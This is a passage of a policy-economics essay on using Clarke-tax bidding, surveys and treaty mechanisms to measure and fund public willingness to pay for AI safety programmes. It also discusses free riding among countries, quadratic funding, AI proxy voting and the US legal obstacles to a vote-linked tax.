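Support also depends on the alternative the pollster offers. In one comparison, 57 percent chose a ban on data centres over a local data centre with no AI rules, but only 38 percent chose the ban over a data centre with safety requirements. Bids would shift in the same way, so a ballot has to state what the government will do if the programme does not go ahead.

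Large majorities in other polls have supported slowing AI down. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute published, found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But 83 percent also thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. Many people must hold both views, and if they faced a price, they would have to decide how much longer to wait for a cure in return for more safety.

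In September 2026, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 percent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while 25 percent opposed it. The article mentions no cost to the voters.

Lundgren and Tallberg used a method that could have produced a dollar figure. In their experiment, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of imaginary regulations. Each regulation favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and was either national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it favoured safety. This can't be converted into dollars because the regulations didn't include a cost. If they had also differed in cost per household, and an extra $50 had made people 12 points less likely to choose one, favouring safety would have been worth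 about $50 to them. Another limitation is that the experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare rather than catastrophe.

In March 2026, the Social Change Lab reported a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It scored AI harms by how willing people were to act after reading about them. Environmental harm scored 100 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

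Someone may be willing to pay $1,000 for a lower chance of extinction but not campaign for it, because she doubts that campaigning would work, so we can't conclude that people value their jobs more than their lives. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find an AI takeover too far from anything they have experienced. If so, people might bid carelessly or very low on a ballot about extinction. Zeckhauser and Sunstein found that a frightening description raises what people will pay for a tiny reduction in risk, so they would predict the opposite. Existing polls can't settle this, so researchers should test several descriptions of the danger.

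### A pilot that combines the two

People's answers can cost them money when their bids are taxed, but a sample of 1,000 is too small for many comparisons. A survey can reach enough people to compare answers across different prices, risk reductions and descriptions. A pilot could use the taxed bids to check and correct the survey's results.

Suppose a state with 5 million adults is considering a fund to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The fund costs $200 million, or $40 per adult, but donors and other governments may contribute, so each adult's final share could be anywhere from $5 to $40. An independent panel will report whether the fund would lower each resident's risk of death by 1 or 10 in a million. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $10 or $100 per resident.

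1. Draw 11,000 adults at random. Assign 1,000 of them to the taxed sample and 10,000 to the survey. If the law allows it, make taking part a duty, like serving on a jury, because most volunteers would probably be people with strong views on AI.
2. Give both groups the same briefing. Pay each person in the taxed sample a fixed fee for attending, whatever they bid.
3. Run the survey while the cost share and the panel's finding are still unknown. Ask each respondent whether they would vote for the fund at a price of $5, $10, $20 or $40 and a risk reduction of 1 or 10 in a million, with both numbers chosen at random. Give half of the respondents a plain description of the danger and half a vivid one. Ask everyone whether they think the survey will count, and ask those who say no for their reasons.
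4. Announce the cost share, for example $10, and collect the taxed bids. Each person makes two bids, one for each finding the panel might reach. Half of them see the smaller risk reduction first. The ballot also includes the question about expected risk reduction and the comprehension checks.
5. Publish the panel's finding and draw lots. With nine chances in ten, the taxed sample decides under Clarke's rule. With one chance in ten, the survey decides by a majority of the respondents who got the price and risk reduction closest to the real ones, and nobody owes a Clarke tax.

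Because of the draw in the last step, a respondent who is asked about $20 knows that her answer could help decide whether everyone pays about $20, which is the condition Carson and Groves require. Prices far above $40 would not be believable, so the survey should leave them out.

At this modest price, if net values have a standard deviation of $100, someone with a net value of $100 can expect to gain only about 60 cents from her taxed bid, so the attendance fee matters more to her than the vote. But the modest price also keeps the tax bills manageable. A person with a net value of $10,000 would be pivotal about half the time and would then owe about $2,500 on average. The sampling error in the average bid would be about $3.

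The vote also needs to be close. If the fund were worth $100 to the average resident and cost $10, the others' net values would add up to about +$90,000 and almost nobody could change the result. The taxed bids would be little better than survey answers. The organisers should therefore run a small trial survey first and choose a fund whose cost is close to what people seem willing to pay.

### Correcting the survey

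The organisers should publish the rule for correcting the survey before anyone answers, so they can't choose a correction that gives the figure they want. The simplest rule compares the survey with the taxed bids at each price. Suppose these are the results for the risk reduction the panel announces, using only the survey respondents who read the plain description.

| Price | Survey respondents who accept it | Taxed bids at or above it |
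|---|---|---|
| $5 | 70% | 60% |
| $10 | 60% | 48% |
| $20 | 48% | 35% |
| $40 | 35% | 22% |

Forty-eight percent of survey respondents accept $20, and 48 percent of taxed bidders bid at least $10. Every other survey price in the table also matches a taxed bid half as large, so the rule would halve the survey values. Researchers could then use the corrected answers to compare groups that are too small in the taxed sample, such as young and old people. They could not assume that the same correction works in another country or for another programme.

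Green and Laffont warn against the related idea of using a small group's bids to remove a bias from a larger group's bids and then basing the decision on the corrected total. Members of the small group would have a reason to misreport, because their bids would affect the correction as well as the sum. The corrected survey should therefore play no part in the decision on the fund. Some bidders may still exaggerate, hoping to influence later AI policy. Comparing shares instead of averages limits their effect, because one person in a sample of 1,000 can change each share by at most a tenth of a percentage point, whatever she bids.

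The survey doesn't measure values above $40, which is $20 after the correction. The amount these higher values add to the average has to come from the taxed bids alone, and a handful of people could account for most of it.

### Results that would discredit the figure

The organisers should also decide beforehand which results would make the figure unusable. The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but the organisers should not change them after seeing the answers.

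- People hardly respond to the size of the risk. At these sums, a risk reduction ten times as large should be worth nearly ten times as much. If the average taxed bid is less than five times as large, people are mostly bidding on the idea of AI safety. The fairest comparison uses only the first bid each person makes, because someone who sees both questions may raise her second bid just to look consistent.
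- The vivid description raises the share who accept a price by more than 10 percentage points. The figure would then depend heavily on who wrote the ballot.
- Removing the ten largest taxed bids reverses the decision or halves the average.
- The correction isn't stable. If survey values are twice the taxed bids at $10 but five times as high at $40, no single correction works.
- A large share of the bids are exactly $10, which would suggest that people copied the cost share from the ballot.
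- Most survey respondents think that officials will ignore them, or the result changes depending on whether researchers count the protest answers.
- More than a fifth of the taxed sample refuses to bid. The rest may then no longer represent the state, even if the original draw was fair.

Failing one of these tests would not necessarily make the decision on the fund wrong. If people don't respond to the size of the risk reduction, for example, their bids may still show what they would pay for this fund. But the government could not use those bids to value any other programme. Suppose the average bid is $15 for both risk reductions. Dividing by the smaller one gives a value of $15 million per life, and dividing by the larger gives $1.5 million, so an official could pick whichever number supported the decision they wanted on the next AI programme.

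## Getting the mechanism adopted despite free riding

A state will run a pilot like this only if somebody persuades it to, and people have good reason to leave that work to others. The free riding that the mechanism is meant to overcome could therefore prevent its adoption.

### Where the objection comes from

The political scientist Robert Bates argued in 1988 that a new institution is "subject to the very incentive problems it is supposed to resolve". Even if everyone would gain equally from new rules for cooperating, he reasoned, rational people would leave the work of introducing the rules to others, so nobody would introduce them. Ostrom (1990) quotes him in *An institutional approach to CPR self-governance*, in a discussion of how people manage shared resources such as fisheries.

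In a 1977 exchange in *Public Choice*, Groves and Ledyard listed five other problems with the Clarke tax in *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*: it wastes the surplus it collects, it can bankrupt people, it may never reach a stable outcome, and both individuals and coalitions can manipulate it. Tideman and Tullock replied that none of these made it unacceptable. They added a sixth weakness that they considered more serious, that people have too little reason to work out their preferences, but said every method of collective choice shares it. Groves and Ledyard answered that nobody had conclusively shown the mechanism to be better than its rivals. In 1979, the political scientist William Riker also questioned its merits in *Is "a New and Superior Process" Really Superior?*

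The sixth weakness is the attention problem. None of the six concerns how a society would come to adopt the mechanism, but Bates's argument does, and it extends easily to AI risk. If a better way of choosing AI policy is worth $10 to each of 250 million adults, it is worth $2.5 billion in total, but someone who spends a month campaigning for it gains only $10.

### Attention when the gain is 2 cents

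People may bid even when their expected gain is only 2 cents. Millions vote in ordinary elections, where their expected private gain is also tiny. Many of them vote from a sense of duty or because they enjoy supporting a cause.

These motives would bring people to the ballot but might also distort their bids. *Clarke-Groves-Tideman-Tullock "perfect" scheme for voting-with-money*, a page on a voting-reform website, describes Howard Margolis's objection that the satisfaction people get from voting probably far exceeds anything the tax could take from them. A citizen might enjoy making an enormous bid to save humanity, and the gesture would cost her almost nothing. If she overstates her net value by d dollars, her average loss is

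(d²/2) × 0.4/(σ√N),

where N is the number of bidders and σ is the standard deviation of their net values, as in the formula for the expected tax. She loses money only if the others' net values add up to something between her true opposite and her false one, and then she loses half of d on average. With 100 million bidders and a σ of $1,000, overstating her value by $2,000 costs her 8 cents. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the same exaggeration costs her $25. Sampling therefore discourages empty gestures as well as carelessness.

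A government could also pay people for their time. Paying a sample of 1,000 people $200 each for a day of briefings would cost $200,000. Paying all 250 million adults the same amount would cost $50 billion, twice what the national testing institute would cost over its ten years. A fee only gets people to attend, so those in the sample also need the larger stake in the result.

### Letting an AI model bid

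Small investors in mutual funds also have little reason to read the proposals that companies put to a vote, because each investor's share is so small. When the asset manager Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, 2 percent of those eligible signed up. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose that language models vote for the rest.

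Under their scheme, an investor answers questions about her background and views, and updates her answers from time to time. The model then estimates the probability that she would support each proposal, and the fund adds up these probabilities, weighted by how much each person has invested. The fund can check the model by comparing the predictions with real votes. Fulay and colleagues hope that later models could predict how an investor would vote if she had far more time and knowledge.

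A Clarke tax needs a dollar amount from each citizen. To find it, the model could estimate the chance that the citizen would accept a programme at $10, $20, $50 and so on. The bid would be the price at which that chance falls to one half. If one interview served for 100 programmes, each bid would take little effort.

If a model predicts what a citizen would bid today, its prediction will reflect her ignorance of the question. Predicting what she would bid after studying it requires an assumption about what she would learn about the danger of AI, which is the point on which experts disagree most. It is safer to use the model only to estimate how much she values a given cut in risk, and to have people estimate the size of the cut.

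Fulay and colleagues warn that models that vote on people's behalf may predict some groups' preferences less accurately than others', and that people who hand over their votes may lose interest in the issues. They also call AI representatives "incorruptible", which is hard to accept when the supplier has a stake in the vote. Suppose 100 million citizens use a model from a company whose products the programme would delay, and the model bids $10 too little for each of them, lowering the total by $1 billion. No single citizen's bid changes the decision, so nobody owes a Clarke tax, and the company wouldn't owe it even if a citizen did. Clarke's rule deters individuals from lying but doesn't deter coalitions, and a model that bids for 100 million people acts like a coalition.

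The company might affect the total in the same way without intending to, by training the model to reassure customers about AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

A government could assign models from several suppliers to citizens at random and compare the average bids. This would expose a bias peculiar to one company but not one shared by the whole industry. To find a shared bias, the government would need a sample of people who had studied the question and bid for themselves. It could then let that sample decide and do without the models. AI representatives look more useful for hundreds of small decisions than for one vote on catastrophic risk, because organising a sample for every small decision would be too expensive.

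### Participation among ten countries

A national government can bill every citizen, so nobody avoids their cost share by staying at home. Nobody can do the same to countries.

Theorists often assume that someone who refuses to take part gets nothing. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) makes this assumption in studying people who don't foresee every possible outcome when they sign up. Even so, it finds that Clarke mechanisms typically fail to attract everyone unless a further condition holds, which it considers plausible for public projects. A country that stays out of an AI agreement gets much more than nothing, because it still receives the protection that the members pay for.

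In *A Voluntary Participation Game with a Non-Excludable Public Good*, Saijo and Yamato (1999) model people who first decide whether to take part in a mechanism. The mechanism works perfectly among those who join, and everyone else enjoys the result for free. Saijo and Yamato show that universal participation is still often unstable, because someone would gain by leaving.

Suppose ten identical countries can fund AI safety research together. Each values total spending of G billion dollars at

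ln G billion dollars,

so every doubling of the total is worth another $693 million to it. The countries that take part choose the amount that is best for them as a group and share the cost equally. With k participants, an extra dollar of research is worth k/G dollars to the group. They keep spending until this falls to one dollar, which happens when G equals k. Each participant therefore pays $1 billion, however many there are.

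The table measures each country's gain against having $1 billion of research for nothing.

| Countries taking part | Total spending | Gain to each participant | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | −$1.00 billion | $0 |
| 2 | $2 billion | −$0.31 billion | +$0.69 billion |
| 5 | $5 billion | +$0.61 billion | +$1.61 billion |
| 9 | $9 billion | +$1.20 billion | +$2.20 billion |
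| 10 | $10 billion | +$1.30 billion | No outsiders |

If nine countries already take part, a tenth would pay $1 billion to raise total spending from $9 billion to $10 billion, which is worth $105 million to it. If only one country takes part, a second would pay $1 billion for safety worth $693 million to it. So no country wants to join once another is taking part, and the ten end up with $1 billion of research instead of $10 billion. Together they are $14 billion worse off than if all had joined.

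Every participant in the table reports its value honestly. Because the countries are identical and share the cost equally, none is pivotal and none owes a Clarke tax. The mechanism works as designed, but nine-tenths of the research still goes undone.

The table assumes identical countries, which makes free riding look as bad as possible. Suppose instead that one large country values the research at six times ln G and four small ones value it at ln G each. The best total is still $10 billion, but the large country would spend $6 billion alone. If one or two countries have most of the wealth at stake, spending could come much closer to the best total than it does in the table, though those countries would pay nearly all of it.

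*Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 2000) examines a project that either happens or doesn't. (The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome.) Suppose an AI testing laboratory costs $10 billion and is worth $3 billion to each of ten countries, so four countries are enough to make it worthwhile. If exactly four negotiate, each pays $2.5 billion and gains a net $500 million, while the other six gain $3 billion each without paying.

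That outcome is stable, but all ten countries would rather be among the six that stay out. If they can't settle in advance who pays, each may leave its decision partly to chance. Joining and staying out are equally attractive when each country joins with a probability of about 13 percent, and the chance that at least four join is then about 3 percent. A laboratory worth $30 billion would almost never open, even though it would cost only $10 billion. Dixit and Olson find better outcomes in other versions of their model, but even a very small cost of taking part can prevent the efficient outcome.

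### Making countries join

A treaty could include a clause that lets it take effect only if all ten countries ratify it. Each country would then have to choose between full membership and no agreement, and full membership is better. But if one country refused, the other nine would still gain $1.2 billion each by going ahead without it. A country that expects them to do so will refuse, so the clause works only if the other nine would abandon the treaty.

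Penalties are more promising. In the example, a country would stay in the full agreement if the penalty for leaving were more than $895 million, which is the $1 billion it would save by leaving minus the $105 million of safety it would lose. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, penalized countries outside the treaty by restricting its members' trade with them in the chemicals it controlled.

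For AI, the obvious thing to withhold is computing power. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that AI computing power can be detected and measured, and that suppliers can refuse it to particular users. It proposes a system in which a community votes on what an AI agent may do and enforces the decision through a signed licence for computing time. The system excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, for which the paper considers a market inappropriate and recommends a fixed safety limit. An AI treaty could use the enforcement method without the market, by refusing advanced chips to countries that don't join.

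Such a penalty would have little effect on countries that can make their own chips. It would also create another free-rider problem among exporters inside the treaty. They would lose sales by enforcing the ban, so each would like to keep selling while the others enforce it.

### Voluntary substitutes

Some economists have tried to design voluntary schemes that give people a reason to join. Tabarrok (1998), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, starts from the kind of pledge that crowdfunding sites use, which binds people only if enough others pledge too. He adds a rule that if too few people pledge, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who did.

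Suppose an organiser asks all ten countries to pledge $1 billion each for the testing laboratory and promises each signatory $50 million if any country refuses. Each country then does better by signing, whatever the others do. If the other nine sign, a country gains $2 billion by signing and nothing by refusing. If another country refuses, a country that signs collects $50 million.

The argument works only if the organiser requires all ten signatures. If nine were enough, a country that expected the other nine to sign would keep its money and not sign. The organiser must also know that the laboratory is worth more than $1 billion to every country. If it is worth only $500 million to one of them, that country may refuse, and the organiser would owe the other nine $450 million in bonuses. With 250 million citizens, somebody would certainly refuse, so the organiser would have to set a target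 below full participation. Hardly anyone's pledge would then decide whether the target was met.

The signatures would also be weak evidence of how much countries value the laboratory. A country might sign because the laboratory is worth at least $1 billion to it, or because it expects the scheme to fail and wants the bonus.

Quadratic funding instead adds public money to private contributions. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Suppose three AI developers give $4 million, $1 million and $1 million to a safety project. Working in millions, the square roots are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so the project receives $16 million. The developers pay $6 million of this, and a public matching fund pays the other $10 million.

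The formula encourages contributions because each extra dollar a developer gives adds more than a dollar to the project's funding. At these amounts, another dollar from the first developer adds $2, and one from either of the others adds $4. The first developer therefore keeps giving until an extra dollar of project funding is worth 50 cents to it, and the other two keep giving until it is worth 25 cents to each of them. These values add up to $1, the cost of that extra dollar of funding, so the three fund the efficient amount.

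*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes this method to fund safety research. Developers of very large models would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run based on experts' estimates of its risk. The government would use the fees to match developers' contributions to research that could lower the risk and their future fees. Trout points out that only the developers would then have to coordinate, rather than countless potential victims.

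The scheme needs protection against fraud. A developer that gives $4 million under its own name gets no match, but if it poses as four donors of $1 million each, the project receives $16 million. The contributions would also measure how much developers who want lower fees value research, rather than how much citizens value safety.

Quadratic funding still requires compulsion, because somebody has to provide the matching fund. In the ten-country example, each country would contribute $100 million and the fund would add $9 billion, for the efficient total of $10 billion. Trout's developers must pay their fees, but each of the ten countries could leave the $9 billion to the other nine.

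### Who would campaign for it

Tideman's trial with student fraternities illustrates the promotion problem on a small scale. According to *Clarke-Groves-Tideman-Tullock "perfect" scheme for voting-with-money*, he paid the fraternities to use the Clarke tax for about a year. Afterwards, members said they preferred ordinary voting, by 108 to 56, because the tax took more administrative work. They preferred the tax, by 112 to 42, for any issue whose proposer was willing to pay a fee to cover that work, but nobody paid the fee in the following year.

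We would expect this from Bates's argument, since the proposer would have paid for a better decision that everyone enjoyed. It would also have happened if the members didn't think better decisions were worth much, and they had some reason to think so, because the taxes had exceeded the gains in a trial.

Interest among researchers faded as well. Posner and Weyl (2017) recall the "initial optimism" about the mechanism in the 1970s. The 1977 special issue on the mechanism inspired their conference forty years later, but the conference was about quadratic voting.

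However, the promotion problem does not show that nobody will ever adopt the mechanism. The same problem applies to every law with widely shared benefits, and governments often pass such laws. Two recent AI laws are examples, since any extra safety they provide also protects people who have never heard of them. In September 2025, California enacted a law that requires the developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York enacted a similar one that December.

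Ostrom writes that Bates found it puzzling that people manage to create institutions. They manage it partly because a few people gain much more than everybody else. Legislators win votes and a reputation, and advocacy groups employ staff whose job is to campaign. *The New Institutionalism* (Bates, 2014) compares creating an institution to making an investment. The founders fill its top posts with people who share their goals, and junior staff come to depend on its survival for their careers, so the institution soon has people with private reasons to defend it.

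Donors can also help overcome free riding. Suppose a campaign costs $10 million and raises the chance of a $25 billion improvement in policy by 1 percentage point. The expected benefit is $250 million, but it is shared among so many people that no ordinary citizen would pay for the campaign. A philanthropist who has already decided to give the $10 million away doesn't need a private return, and might consider this a very good grant.

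A Clarke tax is still harder to promote than the California law. That law puts most of its costs on a few companies, while a vote-linked tax can charge voters. Legislators would also have to approve a tax that takes a decision away from them. By contrast, Colorado's Democrats adopted quadratic voting because it helped them sort their own bills, and they kept control of the budget.

Supporters may also disagree about the details. Ostrom reports Bates's point that people who all want new rules can still fail to agree on which ones, because each prefers the rules that suit them best. Suppose everyone prefers a vote on the testing institute to no vote, but low earners want cost shares that rise with income and high earners want equal shares. Each side may then block the other's bill.

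A foundation that already funds AI safety research is the most likely sponsor of a trial. University economists would have a professional reason to run it, and a state budget office might want to know what a programme is worth to residents before asking them to pay. A foundation known for its fears about AI would benefit from a sceptical partner, because neither side could then easily dismiss the result.

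AI companies that the programme would delay are the obvious opponents. Groups that defend equal voting rights would probably object to giving rich people more influence. Some AI safety advocates might also object, because polls that mention no price already show large majorities for stricter rules, and a vote tied to real tax bills could show much weaker support.

### Can a government charge people for their votes?

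The Twenty-fourth Amendment may not rule out using a Clarke tax in the United States for a vote on an AI programme, although the voting-reform page says it makes the tax unconstitutional. The amendment forbids the federal government and the states to deny anyone a vote in elections for federal office because they haven't paid a poll tax or any other tax. A vote on an AI programme doesn't elect anyone, and a citizen could take part without paying anything first.

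The greater obstacle is *Harper v. Virginia State Board of Elections* (1966), which struck down poll taxes in state elections too. The Supreme Court reasoned that a state may not make voting conditional on wealth or payment of a fee. A court might well consider a Clarke tax the same kind of wrong, because citizens who can pay more have more influence over the result. That would remain true even if, as defenders could answer, most citizens would never owe the tax and those who can't afford it keep their vote. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the Court did allow landowners' votes to count in proportion to the value of their land, but only for a district with a narrow purpose that mainly affected those landowners, whereas a programme to prevent human extinction affects everyone.

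Collecting the tax creates further legal problems. If the government requires a deposit before people vote, to make sure they can pay, the deposit looks much more like a poll tax. The deposit would also cost ordinary citizens more than the tax it secures, since one day's interest on $1,000 at 1 percent a year is 2.7 cents, and an ordinary citizen should expect to owe only 2 cents. Somebody must also match names with bids to send out the bills, so the ballot can't be completely secret. American law makes it a crime to pay people for voting in federal elections, so the government would have to keep any paid session separate from those elections.

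An advisory sample avoids most of this. The organisers invite people to a study, pay them to attend and ask them to agree in advance to any charges. Nobody is voting in an election, and the legislature can ignore the result. Relying on volunteers also needn't bring back the participation problem. A person owes her cost share whether or not she joins the sample, and the Clarke tax never exceeds what the changed decision is worth to her, so the attendance fee only has to cover her time.

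But an advisory result weakens the incentive to bid honestly. The first citizen in the earlier five-person example has a net value of $400 and pays a Clarke tax of $300 for changing the decision. If there is only 1 chance in 10 that legislators follow the sample's advice to adopt a programme, changing the advice is worth $40 to her on average. She won't pay $300 for that, so she bids less.

If the legislature has a 1 in 10 chance of acting on an advisory vote, the organisers can correct for this by charging a tenth of the usual tax, or $30, provided that everyone accepts the 1 in 10 figure. A supporter who thinks the real chance is 1 in 20 does best to report half her net value, and an opponent with the same doubts would report half his loss. Distrust of the legislature therefore pulls every bid towards the bidder's cost share, and the study would understate how much people on both sides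 care. A legislature could prevent this by binding itself to a lottery with published odds, but the vote would then no longer be purely advisory, and some of the legal questions would return.

### Prospects for a study, a national vote and a treaty

Free riding is not a serious obstacle to an advisory study, because one foundation could pay the participants without anyone else joining the campaign. Fees of $200 for each of 1,000 bidders and $20 for each of 10,000 survey respondents would total $400,000. A private sponsor could also fund a small programme, but that wouldn't show what citizens would pay for a national one, and only a government can make a national programme depend on the bids. The organisers would therefore need at least one legislature or agency to say publicly how it will use the result.

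A binding national vote could solve the participation problem through ordinary taxation, and using a random sample of voters could make them much more attentive. The hard part is getting people to promote the vote, because it needs a law that offends several organised groups and gives few people a large private gain. In the United States, the vote would also have to survive a challenge under *Harper*, and the Constitution does not provide for a national referendum. A state or city that tried the tax on a low-cost programme would face less opposition, and later campaigners could cite it as an example.

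For an international agreement, the critics' objection is close to decisive. No payment rule among the members can bring in a country that prefers to stay outside, so negotiators have to secure membership first, through penalties or compulsory contributions that the members can enforce. A demand-revealing mechanism could then help the members decide how much to spend. Better estimates of each country's valuation could also help negotiators set fair cost shares, but fair shares alone won't keep countries in the agreement, because each country in the example would still gain $895 million by leaving.
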